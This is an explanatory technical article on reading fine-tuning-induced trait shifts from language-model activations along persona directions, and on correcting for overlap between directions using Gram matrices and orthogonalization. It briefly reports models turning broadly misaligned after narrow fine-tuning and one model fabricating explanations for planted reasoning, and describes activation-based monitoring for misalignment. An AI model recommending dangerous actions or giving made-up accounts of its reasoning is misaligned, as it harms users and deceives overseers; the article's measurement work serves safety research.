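# Separating correlated trait directions when measuring what fine-tuning changed in a language model

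## How a trait shift is read from a model's activations

Fine-tuning trains an already trained language model further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Developers use it to teach a general-purpose model a task, a tone or a body of facts. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input text into output text, and the effects usually extend beyond the task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also recommended dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to programming. They used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. Data without harmful content can also cause it. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues fine-tuned a model on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Its rate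 of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones.

Anyone who fine-tunes a model will want to know which of its traits changed. They can collect many responses and have a judge, usually another language model, rate them. They can also measure how far training shifted the model's activations along a direction that represents a trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) introduced the best-known version of this second method, with directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even at the expense of accuracy. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) uses roughly that definition when its judge rates responses from 0 to 100. Measuring activations takes little compute, since it needs no judge and in some versions no generated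 text. Its weakness is that the directions for different traits overlap.

### Activations, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token has a list of a few thousand numbers, called its activation at that layer. Each layer adds its result to what it received, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Most trait measurements use activations from the residual stream.

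A list of numbers is also a vector, an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. Reading a trait shift relies mostly on two vector operations, the dot product and the cosine. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. When one of them has length 1, the dot product gives the distance the other covers in its direction, much as a walk north-east covers some distance east. For example, the dot product of the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the movement (3, 1) is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1, so it compares only their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. For the two vectors in the example, it is about 0.82.

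Why should any arrow in such a space stand for sycophancy? The working assumption is that models encode many high-level traits as approximately straight directions, and the usual test of it is steering. To steer a model is to add a multiple of a direction to its activations while it generates text; the weights stay as they are, as in the experiments of *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). If adding the "evil" direction yields crueller responses, the label has some justification. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, write the operation as

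h ← h + c · μ · v

where h is the activation, v the direction at length 1, μ the average length of the activations at that layer and c the strength. Because of μ, the strength is a fraction of the activation's usual size; without it, the same coefficient could be a nudge in one model and a violent shove in another. There is a ceiling in any case. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that the responses of Llama 3.3 70B turned to gibberish when the coefficient in their own formula, which has no such scaling, went beyond 0.4 in either direction.

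### The measurement step by step

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the details of a protocol for warning, during training, that a model is starting to become broadly misaligned. The protocol uses seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (the readiness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

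Before any fine-tuning, the researchers prepared five system prompts that call for each trait and five that call for its opposite. A system prompt is the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. For harmlessness, one prompt instructs the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its counterpart instructs it to help with any request and leave safety and ethics aside. Claude Haiku drafted the prompts, and the researchers selected and refined them by hand. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions, including "Is it ever okay to lie?" and a user's announcement that the earth is flat, which gave 150 inputs for each trait and 150 for its opposite.

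For each input they recorded the activation at one chosen layer and at the last token of the prompt, the point at which the model is about to answer and has not yet written a word. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (a₊ − a₋) / ‖a₊ − a₋‖

Here a₊ is the mean of the 150 activations under the trait-inducing prompts, a₋ is the mean under the opposite prompts, and the double bars denote vector length. Both sets of prompts use the same 30 questions, so subtracting the means largely cancels the questions' subject matter and leaves mostly the effect of the instruction.

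Then comes the fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each on 1,000 examples at a time, and took a reading every ten training steps. A reading uses 115 new prompts without a trait instruction: 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 adversarial ones. They average the activations over all 115, at the same layer and token position as before. The activation shift is the difference between the average after training and the average before:

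Δ = a(after) − a(before)

and the raw projection of that shift on a trait is its dot product with the trait direction:

p = Δ · v

A positive p means the model has moved toward the trait-inducing pole. Each trait has its own p, and the formula for it does not include any other trait.

The directions come from the original model and stay fixed, so readings from different checkpoints are comparable. This assumes that a direction still represents the same trait after training has changed the model. Results from Moskvoretskii and colleagues give this assumption some support over a much longer stretch of training. They extracted trait directions from very early checkpoints of the model OLMo-3 and used them to steer the finished chat model. The steering worked, although the earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A direction can apparently change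 a lot and keep some of its effect. A short fine-tune should change it much less, but this is an inference that the protocol does not check.

### Choices that alter the reading

Two groups can follow this recipe faithfully and still get different numbers, because it leaves a good deal open.

A trait direction depends partly on how the prompts are worded. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt their directions from random subsets of three prompts per pole, and the new directions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals. When they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase all 70 prompts, the average fell to 0.88. For power-seeking in the Qwen model it was 0.65, an angle of nearly 50 degrees, so a reading on that direction depends heavily on the wording. The choice of opposite pole also matters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a trait instruction with no instruction, over 1,024 shared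 prompts, so any effect that instructions in general have on the model can end up in every trait vector.

The choice of layer matters because a trait direction changes from layer to layer. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tracked persona vectors through Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that they changed abruptly at particular layers. Ordinary text produced abrupt changes at different layers, which suggests that the persona vectors were not merely following a general reorganisation of the activations. Nghiem and colleagues chose one layer per model by steering. At several candidate layers, they steered towards and away from each trait and had GPT-5-mini compare the responses blind. A change in the expected direction scored 1 point, a tie scored half a point, and a reversal or an incoherent response scored none. They chose layer 14 for Llama and Mistral, 16 for Qwen and 21 for Gemma. The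 scores at those layers are modest. Llama scored 0.689, but Mistral scored only 0.521 (confidence interval 0.473 to 0.568), and a direction with no effect would score just under 0.5. For Mistral, then, the evidence that the directions represent the named traits comes mainly from the prompts used to produce them.

When a shift is measured against several traits, all the trait directions need to come from the same layer. Otherwise they lie in different spaces, and neither the readings nor the cosines between directions can be compared meaningfully. *Persona Matters* (2026) also uses one layer for all its traits. For a single trait, choosing the layer that suits that trait may well be better.

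Researchers also choose which token positions to take activations from. According to Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Chen and colleagues have the model write responses under both kinds of prompt, use a judge to score each response for the trait and for coherence, discard those that fail, and average the activations over the tokens of the remaining responses. That average reflects the trait as the model expresses it, while the last prompt token reflects the state from which the response starts. Frising and Balcells, who derived directions for the five standard dimensions of human personality, found that the directions for one trait agreed reasonably well across positions. However, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, found differences when they derived a sycophancy direction from each position in Qwen2.5-7B and used the directions to make the model less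 sycophantic on 300 questions. The direction from the last prompt token closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour, the one from the response average closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%. The directions came from different layers and acted on different tokens, so this was not a like-for-like comparison, but each clearly carried something that the other lacked.

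Traits can keep the same ranking when activations are read at a different position. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted reasoning that made Qwen3-8B leave an obvious item out of a list. They then asked the model why the item was missing and compared its activations during the made-up explanations with directions for sycophancy, evil and dishonesty. Sycophancy ranked first at both positions. The study tested one model in one unusual situation and involved no fine-tuning.

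The choice of prompts may matter more than any of this. Neutral prompts show what the model is like by default, but they can miss a change that appears only when something provokes it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) maps activations before and after an edit meant to remove a trait. For evil, mainly the activations under trait prompts moved, while those under the matched counterpart prompts stayed roughly where they were. For sycophancy and hallucination, both groups moved. The counterpart prompts alone would therefore have shown little of the change for evil but much of it for the other two traits. The maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so the distances on them are rough. "Neutral" is also not a strict category. The 15 adversarial prompts of Nghiem and colleagues include "I need you to agree with me — just say yes", which comes close to asking for sycophancy.

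A raw projection has no natural unit. Typical activation length differs by a factor of about 80 across the models Nghiem and colleagues study, so they divide each projection by the length of the original model's mean activation. This makes models comparable without changing the order of traits within each model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measure a model's answers to 50 neutral questions along eight persona vectors and express the shift in standard deviations of the activations within one class. This spread can differ between directions, so the trait with the largest raw shift may not have the largest score.

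### One trait or two

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on financial advice and finds that its evil reading has risen by 4 units and its sycophancy reading by 2. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, which is within the range that Nghiem and colleagues measured between their own traits, a shift of 4 units along the evil direction alone would produce both readings. Reporting that the model has become much more evil and somewhat more sycophantic could therefore count half of that shift twice.

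This method can count one change as a shift in two traits. One of the prompts Nghiem and colleagues use to represent the opposite of power-seeking tells the model to be "fully corrigible and deferential to human oversight". They also list corrigibility as a separate trait, so a model that became less corrigible would probably also register as more power-seeking, whether or not it sought power.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that bringing out one trait in a model regularly changes others that nobody targeted, an effect it calls spillover. Both explanations of the financial model are therefore plausible beforehand, and they call for different responses. A developer who believes the second explanation will look for flattery in the training data, which may not contain any.

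A detector that only flags misalignment doesn't need to establish whether correlated trait readings reflect separate changes. Nghiem and colleagues combine all seven readings in one predictor of misalignment, and they warn that the seven form a joint coordinate system rather than a set of disentangled probes. The distinction matters more when someone wants to name the traits that changed. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism as the traits that drifted furthest in their models, but these may be three separate changes or one change measured along three similar directions.

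## How much trait directions overlap, and what that does to a reading

Two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional activation space are almost always close to perpendicular, with a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. Trait directions overlap much more. Nghiem and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of their seven traits in each of four models. The average absolute cosine ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.42 in Gemma, and the most strongly overlapping pair in each model had an absolute cosine between 0.50 and 0.66.

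The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility tend to point the same way, and they point away from the directions for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.

| Model | Mean size of cosine | Largest size | Mean among the four desirable traits | Mean among the other three | Mean between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 | 0.582 | +0.371 | +0.294 | −0.381 |
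| Mistral 7B | 0.331 | 0.640 | +0.384 | +0.207 | −0.336 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.236 | 0.500 | +0.244 | +0.007 | −0.202 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.421 | 0.663 | +0.381 | +0.367 | −0.454 |

In every model except Mistral, the cosine with the largest magnitude is negative. A negative overlap distorts a reading as much as a positive one, but it makes a rise in one trait look like a fall in the other.

Ordinary personality traits overlap at least as much. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) derived directions for the five standard dimensions of human personality from texts labelled high or low on each. Extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and neuroticism had a negative cosine with each of the other four. The appendix that reports these figures doesn't name the model. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) split the same five dimensions into ten poles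 and extracted a direction for each with the method of Chen and colleagues. The cosine was 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless. The paper calls its vectors "approximately orthogonal", but this overstates their separation, since a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of about 41 degrees.

Personality directions can also overlap with directions for traits that worry safety researchers. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) reports preliminary results from four small Llama and Qwen models, in which the sycophancy direction aligned most strongly with extraversion and hardly at all with openness or conscientiousness. If that holds in larger models, a fine-tune that only made a model chattier could raise its sycophancy reading.

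### A mean cosine of zero

A result in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence that trait directions overlap. Across 385 trait directions extracted from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean cosine over all 73,920 pairs was 0.003.

Each of the 385 traits is a scale between two poles, such as cowardly and brave, and the order of the poles is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses the trait's direction and flips the sign of all its cosines, but doesn't change the size of the overlaps. Across hundreds of such scales, the positive and negative cosines cancel.

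Other figures from the same experiment suggest heavy overlap. Two axes account for 59% of the variance among the 385 directions, and the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the vectors effectively fill, is only 5.16. For n vectors of similar length whose average is close to zero, the inverse of that ratio is roughly 1/n plus the mean squared cosine. Since 1/5.16 is 0.194 and 1/385 is 0.003, the mean squared cosine is about 0.19, and a typical cosine is about 0.44 in size. This is well above zero, though the estimate assumes the directions have similar lengths. A summary of overlap should use absolute or squared cosines, as the table above does.

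If anything, measured cosines may be a little low, because every extracted direction contains some noise, and independent noise in two directions pulls their cosine towards zero. When Geng and colleagues built several directions for the same trait, each from a different pair of fictional characters, the median similarity between them was only 0.60. They average over characters to get the final directions, which removes much of this noise but probably not all.

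### Evil, sycophancy, deception and hallucination

For the four traits that fine-tuning studies mention most, published cosines are scarce and the evidence is mostly indirect.

Some of the overlap comes from how researchers define the traits. *Steering at the Source* describes evil as, among other things, "using deception and cruelty as tools", and hallucination as fabricating facts to appear more knowledgeable. Both definitions involve deception, though only the first names it, so a direction extracted from either will very likely overlap with one for deception.

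*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activations of two models down into a shared set of simpler features, to find the features closest to each persona vector. The evil vector combined features for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompting. A feature for elaborate philosophical or dramatic prose was among the ten closest to both the evil and hallucination vectors. No single feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any persona vector, so this shared feature can explain only part of any overlap between the two vectors.

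The missing cosines affect how to interpret published results. Hao and colleagues found that directions related to sycophancy and to deception were both strongly active while models made up explanations. This is evidence of two tendencies if the directions are nearly perpendicular, but if their cosine is 0.6, one tendency could produce much of both readings.

The word "sycophancy" also covers more than one behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) derived separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, in which the model agrees with a user who is right. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The definition in *Steering at the Source* combines praise and agreement, so a direction built on it presumably falls between the two, and its overlap with a third trait will depend on how much of each it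 contains.

In the same experiment, the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but about 0.07 by layer 25. A researcher would conclude from layer 8 that the model does not distinguish the two, but from layer 25 that it separates them almost completely. This makes a cosine hard to use when the layer isn't reported.

### Where the overlap comes from

Some of the overlap comes from the training text, because the people who wrote it associate some traits with others. Feng and colleagues attribute their largest cosines to writers' tendency to describe calm people as steady and reliable, and outgoing people as impulsive.

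Geng and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, using 77 million ratings in which volunteers had scored fictional characters on traits. They counted two traits as similar when the same characters scored high on both, then compared these similarities with those between the model's trait directions. The two sets had a correlation of 0.77 over all pairs of traits, and 0.71 after they removed pairs from the same cluster of near-synonyms, so the model's trait directions reflect more than which words mean the same thing.

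The comparison is weakened because associations in the human ratings could have entered the directions through the choice of characters. To bring out a trait, the researchers had the model play the characters with the most extreme ratings on it, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning, and the model presumably knows Baelish's other traits too. A control experiment suggests that the choice of characters accounts for only part of the agreement. On 220 traits for which both methods worked, the correlation was 0.78 for prompts with characters and 0.64 for prompts with trait words alone.

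Extraction prompts can also create overlap that has little to do with what the model has learned. For example, Nghiem and colleagues use a power-seeking prompt that describes a "fully corrigible" model, and corrigibility is another trait on their panel. Their paraphrasing test cannot detect this problem because they instructed GPT-4.1 to preserve the behaviour each prompt describes, so a faithful paraphrase would still describe a corrigible model.

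The format of the answers can do the same. *Who's asking?* (2024) compares vectors for traits such as selfishness and power-seeking, derived from yes-or-no answers. Vectors that predicted "Yes" had higher cosines than vectors that predicted "No", whatever the traits meant, and the table of cosines looked like a checkerboard. The answer word was not the only influence, since vectors for which "Yes" matched the behaviour still separated into two groups from the middle layers onwards. But unless the answers are balanced, the cosines partly reflect which answer matched each behaviour rather than how the traits relate.

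A third source of overlap is whatever all the trait prompts have in common. Comparing opposite poles removes the effect of being instructed at all, but not effects that occur at only one pole. An example would be more dramatic prose when the model plays a villain.

The model's reluctance to act out harmful traits could be another source of overlap. When Geng and colleagues used trait words alone, the model often declined to act out the harmful end of a scale. On 18 of 54 morally loaded scales, they could not collect even ten usable responses for that end. They discard weak responses, as Chen and colleagues do, but a protocol that records activations before the model writes anything has no responses to discard. If the model reacts similarly to instructions to be dishonest and instructions to be harmful, both directions will include that shared reaction. This is a conjecture, but it would help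 explain why desirable traits cluster so consistently in Nghiem and colleagues' measurements.

Geng and colleagues averaged their 385 directions, and the result had only 6.8% of the length of a typical direction, so no single component enters them all with the same sign. However, a common component that separates good poles from bad ones could still be present. Its sign in each direction would depend on which pole came first, so it would cancel in the average, just as the cosines do.

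An overlap between trait directions changes a reading in the same way whatever caused it, but the cause affects how a researcher should handle it. Better prompts can remove an overlap that the prompts created, but not one that the model learned from its training text, so the researcher has to allow for the learned overlap in the calculation.

### From overlap to readings

The calculation starts with a table of cosines. Take a panel of n trait directions v₁ to vₙ, each of length 1. The entry in row i and column j of the table is

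Gᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ

Mathematicians call such a table a Gram matrix. Every entry on its diagonal is 1, because each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, and the two halves on either side of the diagonal mirror each other. This is the Gram matrix of the five personality directions that Bhandari and colleagues measured:

| | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
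| Agreeableness | 1 | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.334 | 1 | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | 0.246 | 0.036 | 1 | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | −0.554 | −0.411 | −0.456 | 1 | −0.479 |
| Openness | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.682 | −0.479 | 1 |

Now suppose that fine-tuning has moved the model by some activation shift Δ. Any shift splits into a weighted sum of the panel's directions and a remainder r that is perpendicular to all of them:

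Δ = β₁v₁ + β₂v₂ + … + βₙvₙ + r

The weight βⱼ is the amount of movement along trait j. The weights are unique if no direction in the panel is a linear combination of the others.

The raw projection on trait i is the dot product of Δ with vᵢ. Taking that dot product term by term gives

pᵢ = β₁(v₁ · vᵢ) + β₂(v₂ · vᵢ) + … + βₙ(vₙ · vᵢ) + r · vᵢ

The last term is zero, because r is perpendicular to vᵢ. Each of the other dot products is an entry of the Gram matrix, so pᵢ is the sum of Gᵢⱼβⱼ over all traits j. For the whole panel at once:

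p = Gβ

Each reading is therefore the movement along its own trait plus the movement along every other trait, with each of those other movements multiplied by the cosine between its direction and the one being read. If all the directions were perpendicular, G would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then p would equal β, and each reading would be the movement along its own trait alone.

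The personality directions overlap, so a change along one also alters the readings for others. Suppose a fine-tune moves a model 10 units along the extraversion direction only. The extraversion reading is 10, as it should be, but the other readings are 6.8 for openness, 2.5 for agreeableness, 0.4 for conscientiousness and −4.6 for neuroticism. A report based on these numbers would describe a model that had become more outgoing, much more open to experience and noticeably less anxious, when only its extraversion had changed.

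Overlap can hide a real change as well as produce a false one. If the model moves 10 units along neuroticism and 4.56 along extraversion, the extraversion reading is 4.56 − 0.456 × 10 = 0, even though the model did move along extraversion.

Moderate overlaps also add up when several traits move together. The four desirable traits in Llama have an average cosine of 0.37. If every pair had exactly that cosine, and three of the traits fell by 1 unit while honesty stayed the same, the reading would be −1.74 for each of the three and −1.11 for honesty. Honesty would then appear to fall by more than any of the other traits actually did. Checking only for cosines above a threshold such as 0.5 would miss this error, because each pair's overlap is below the threshold.

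### When readings rise and fall together

The Gram matrix also determines how readings vary across a collection of fine-tunes. Suppose the shifts are unrelated to the traits and equally likely to point in any direction. The covariance between two readings is then proportional to the dot product of the two trait directions, and their correlation equals the cosine between those directions. If the cosine between the evil and sycophancy directions is 0.6, their readings would have a correlation of about 0.6 over many fine-tunes, even if none of the training involved either trait. Such a correlation is therefore not enough to show that evil and sycophancy tend to develop together.

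Nghiem and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the size of this effect. They replaced each measured shift with a random one of the same length, projected it onto the seven trait directions, and calculated how much of the variation in the readings a single axis could explain, repeating this 1,000 times per model. With perpendicular directions and very many fine-tunes, one axis would explain about a seventh of the variation, or 14%. In the simulation, the 95th percentile of this share was between 64% and 78%, depending on the model. Part of the excess over 14% comes from having only 12 fine-tunes per model, with shifts of unequal length. For the real shifts, one axis explained 85% to nearly 100% of the variation, so overlap does not account for the whole pattern. But without this baseline, a researcher could easily mistake a share of 60% for a discovery about fine-tuning.

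An overlap between two trait directions does not have to produce an equal overlap in behaviour. Feng and colleagues steered a model with their nervous direction, which has a cosine of 0.60 with their careless direction. Steering this way shifts activations along the nervous direction alone, so the reading on the careless direction would be 60% of the reading on the nervous one. At the highest steering strength, the judge's score for nervousness rose by 84 points out of 100 and its score for carelessness by 15, less than a fifth as much. Judge scores are not proportional to distances in activation space, so the ratio of scores is not strictly comparable with the ratio of readings. Still, someone relying on the careless reading would have expected a much larger change in behaviour than the judge found.

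### A worked case: evil and sycophancy

The simplest panel has two traits. Take evil and sycophancy, with a cosine of 0.6 between their directions, and a fine-tuned model with raw projections of 10 on evil and 8 on sycophancy. The numbers are invented, but a cosine of 0.6 is in the range of the largest overlaps in the four models of Nghiem and colleagues. Written out, p = Gβ becomes two equations:

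10 = β(evil) + 0.6 β(sycophancy)

8 = 0.6 β(evil) + β(sycophancy)

A model that had moved 10 units along the evil direction alone would have readings of 10 for evil and 6 for sycophancy. Movement along evil is therefore enough to produce three quarters of this model's sycophancy reading, although at face value the readings suggest that it became considerably more evil and almost as much more sycophantic.

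The other 2 units must come from movement along sycophancy, which also raises the evil reading by 0.6 per unit. The model therefore moved less than 10 units along evil, so evil explains less than 6 of the 8 units and sycophancy explains more than 2. Solving the two equations together gives about 8.1 units of movement along evil and 3.1 along sycophancy.

We still need two movements to explain the readings if we start from sycophancy instead. A shift of 8 units along sycophancy alone would have produced readings of 8 on sycophancy and 4.8 on evil, which is less than half of the measured evil reading.

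The corrected values depend on the cosine being right. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.6, a shift of 10 units along evil alone would produce readings of exactly 10 for evil and 8 for sycophancy, and there would be no reason to think the model had also moved along sycophancy. An error of 0.2 is plausible. Paraphrasing the extraction prompts noticeably turned the directions of Nghiem and colleagues, and such turns can considerably change how much directions overlap. Researchers who report corrected values should also report the cosines they used, and ideally how much those cosines vary across sets of prompts.

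### Cosines depend on the metric

A cosine also depends on how one measures length. The ordinary dot product gives every coordinate of an activation the same weight, but activations vary far more along some axes than along others. A unit of movement along an axis where they hardly ever vary is unusual, and a unit along a very variable axis is routine. To take account of this, researchers sometimes whiten the space, which means rescaling it so that ordinary activations vary equally in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations, the whitened cosine of two directions u and w is

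uᵀΣ⁻¹w / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u × wᵀΣ⁻¹w)

With no whitening, Σ⁻¹ drops out and the formula gives the ordinary cosine.

Whitening can change the overlap between two directions substantially. In the worked case, let the evil direction be (0.894, 0.447) and the sycophancy direction be (0.894, −0.447). Their cosine is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose ordinary activations vary twice as widely along the first axis as along the second. Whitening then halves the first coordinate of each direction relative to the second, giving (0.447, 0.447) and (0.447, −0.447), which are perpendicular. If activations instead vary twice as widely along the second axis, the whitened cosine is 0.88. The same two directions can therefore overlap strongly or not at all after whitening, depending on the spread of ordinary activations, which has nothing to do with evil or sycophancy.

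Geng and colleagues compared their trait directions by Pearson correlation, which first subtracts each vector's average entry. When they used the cosine instead, the agreement with the human ratings stayed the same to four decimal places. But cosines also depend on the spread of the activations, which subtracting an average doesn't change. Bhandari and colleagues standardise their activations separately for each trait and layer before they compute directions, whereas Nghiem and colleagues use raw activations. The cosines of 0.68 between extraversion and openness and 0.66 in Gemma are therefore not quite on the same scale.

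Whitening is suited to measuring how unusual a movement is, and the ordinary dot product is suited to comparing a shift with what steering adds to the activations. The equation p = Gβ holds under either metric, as long as the readings, the Gram matrix and the perpendicular remainder all use the same one. If there is no remainder, the weights β are also the same under either metric, because the shift is then exactly a weighted sum of the directions, and that sum does not depend on the angles between them.

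Combining a cosine from one metric with projections from the other causes errors. In the example where whitening makes evil and sycophancy perpendicular, the raw projections of 10 and 8 still need correcting, because they come from the ordinary dot product, under which the cosine is 0.6. A researcher who combined them with the whitened cosine of 0 would wrongly conclude that no correction was necessary.

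## Orthogonalized and partial projections

In the worked example, the raw projections are 10 on evil and 8 on sycophancy, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, so part of the model's shift counts towards both projections. To correct them, a researcher has to assign this shared part to one trait, divide it between the two, or exclude it from both. Each option has its own standard procedure, and the results differ considerably.

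### One trait at a time

Orthogonalization replaces overlapping directions with perpendicular ones. The best-known procedure takes its name from the mathematicians Jørgen Pedersen Gram and Erhard Schmidt, and it goes through the traits in sequence. The first direction stays as it is. The second loses whatever part of it points along the first, and the remainder is scaled back to length 1:

e₁ = v₁

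e₂ = (v₂ − (v₂ · e₁) e₁) / ‖v₂ − (v₂ · e₁) e₁‖

The procedure removes the third direction's components along both e₁ and e₂, and continues in the same way through the panel. The new reading for each trait is the dot product of the activation shift with that trait's new direction.

If evil comes first, its reading remains 10. The sycophancy direction loses 0.6 times the evil direction, which leaves a remainder of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, and its reading becomes

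(8 − 0.6 × 10) / 0.8 = 2.5

If sycophancy comes first, its reading remains 8 and the one for evil becomes

(10 − 0.6 × 8) / 0.8 = 6.5

The same model therefore looks mainly more evil in one order and mainly more sycophantic in the other, and nothing in the activations favours either order. Putting evil first assumes that any change both traits could explain is due to evil. This can be reasonable if, for example, the training data were full of cruelty and contained no flattery, and a researcher wanted to know how much sycophancy appeared beyond what the rise in evil accounts for. But if the order is arbitrary, such as alphabetical, the result depends on an assumption that nobody has justified.

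A panel of seven traits can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but each trait has at most 64 different readings, because its reading depends only on which traits come before it, not on their order. The reading for whichever trait comes first is its raw projection. A researcher with no reason to prefer one order could report the range of readings for each trait, which for evil in the worked case is 6.5 to 10.

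### All traits at once

Symmetric orthogonalization, which the quantum chemist Per-Olov Löwdin introduced, needs no order. It turns all the directions together until they are perpendicular, and it keeps the sum of squared distances between the old and new directions as small as possible. If the rows of a matrix V are the trait directions, the new directions are the rows of

W = G^(−1/2) V

and the new readings are G^(−1/2) p. Here G^(−1/2) is the matrix that gives the inverse of the Gram matrix when multiplied by itself. For two traits with a cosine of 0.6, its diagonal entries are (1/√1.6 + 1/√0.4)/2 = 1.1859 and the other two are (1/√1.6 − 1/√0.4)/2 = −0.3953. The numbers 1.6 and 0.4 are one plus and one minus the cosine. The readings are then

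evil: 1.1859 × 10 − 0.3953 × 8 = 8.70

sycophancy: 1.1859 × 8 − 0.3953 × 10 = 5.53

The original directions are about 53 degrees apart. To make them orthogonal, the symmetric procedure rotates each by about 18 degrees, whereas the sequential procedure rotates one by about 37 degrees and leaves the other unchanged.

The squares of perpendicular readings sum to the squared length of the part of the shift that lies in the plane of the two directions. Here the sum is 106.25, both for the symmetric readings of 8.70 and 5.53 and for either pair of sequential readings. The squares of the raw projections sum to 164 because the common movement counts twice. Symmetric orthogonalization therefore suits a researcher who wants to describe the whole shift along axes that stay close to the original traits.

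Symmetric orthogonalization is less suitable for finding out which trait moved. Suppose a model moves 10 units along the evil direction and nowhere else. Its raw projections are 10 on evil and 6 on sycophancy, and symmetric orthogonalization changes them to 9.49 and 3.16. The false sycophancy reading is smaller but still there.

### Every other trait removed

A partial projection measures each trait after removing all the others from its direction. Let uᵢ be the part of vᵢ that a weighted sum of the other directions in the panel can reproduce. The residual direction and the reading are

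qᵢ = (vᵢ − uᵢ) / ‖vᵢ − uᵢ‖

tᵢ = Δ · qᵢ

This is the reading a trait would get in last place in the sequential procedure, so in the worked case it is 6.5 for evil and 2.5 for sycophancy. It can also be calculated from the Gram matrix and the raw projections alone, as

tᵢ = (G⁻¹p)ᵢ / √((G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

where the numerator is the trait's coefficient in a joint regression on the whole panel.

When only one trait has moved, the partial projections of all the others are zero, whichever trait it was. The other procedures do not guarantee this:

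| Procedure | Worked case: evil | Worked case: sycophancy | 10 units of evil only: evil | 10 units of evil only: sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Sequential, evil first | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Sequential, sycophancy first | 6.5 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Symmetric | 8.70 | 5.53 | 9.49 | 3.16 |
| Partial | 6.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 0 |

A partial projection is the right choice for testing whether a trait is needed to explain the shift, given the others in the panel. In the worked case, evil alone cannot explain the readings, because 2.5 units remain for sycophancy. Partial projection can also reveal a change hidden by overlap between traits. In the earlier example, movement along neuroticism brought the raw extraversion reading down to zero, but the partial projection for extraversion is about 4.1 if the panel contains only those two traits.

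The drawback of partial projections is that they leave out movement the directions share. The squares of 6.5 and 2.5 sum to 48.5, less than half of 106.25. The loss is much worse with near-synonyms. Suppose someone adds cruelty to a panel that already contains evil, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.9. A shift of 10 units midway between them has a raw projection of about 9.7 on each, but a partial projection of only 2.2 on each. A reader who saw only the partial projections could conclude that little had happened, although the model had moved a long way towards something both words describe.

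How much of a direction remains after the others are projected out depends on the whole panel. For the five personality directions whose Gram matrix appeared earlier, the cosine between each residual direction and the original is 0.83 for conscientiousness, 0.81 for agreeableness, 0.72 for neuroticism, 0.66 for extraversion and 0.65 for openness. Residual openness is therefore about 49 degrees from the direction the researchers extracted and labelled. Scaling it back to length 1 also magnifies any error in the original direction by about 50%. It therefore helps to report these cosines next to the partial projections.

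### Steering with the corrected directions

Most evidence on what orthogonalization does to trait directions comes from steering experiments. Bhandari and colleagues, who measured those five personality directions, report that making all of them perpendicular led to a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", though they don't give figures. They argue that traits share some structure that the model needs to write coherently, and that removing all of it takes the directions outside the range of activations the model normally produces. They instead corrected only pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

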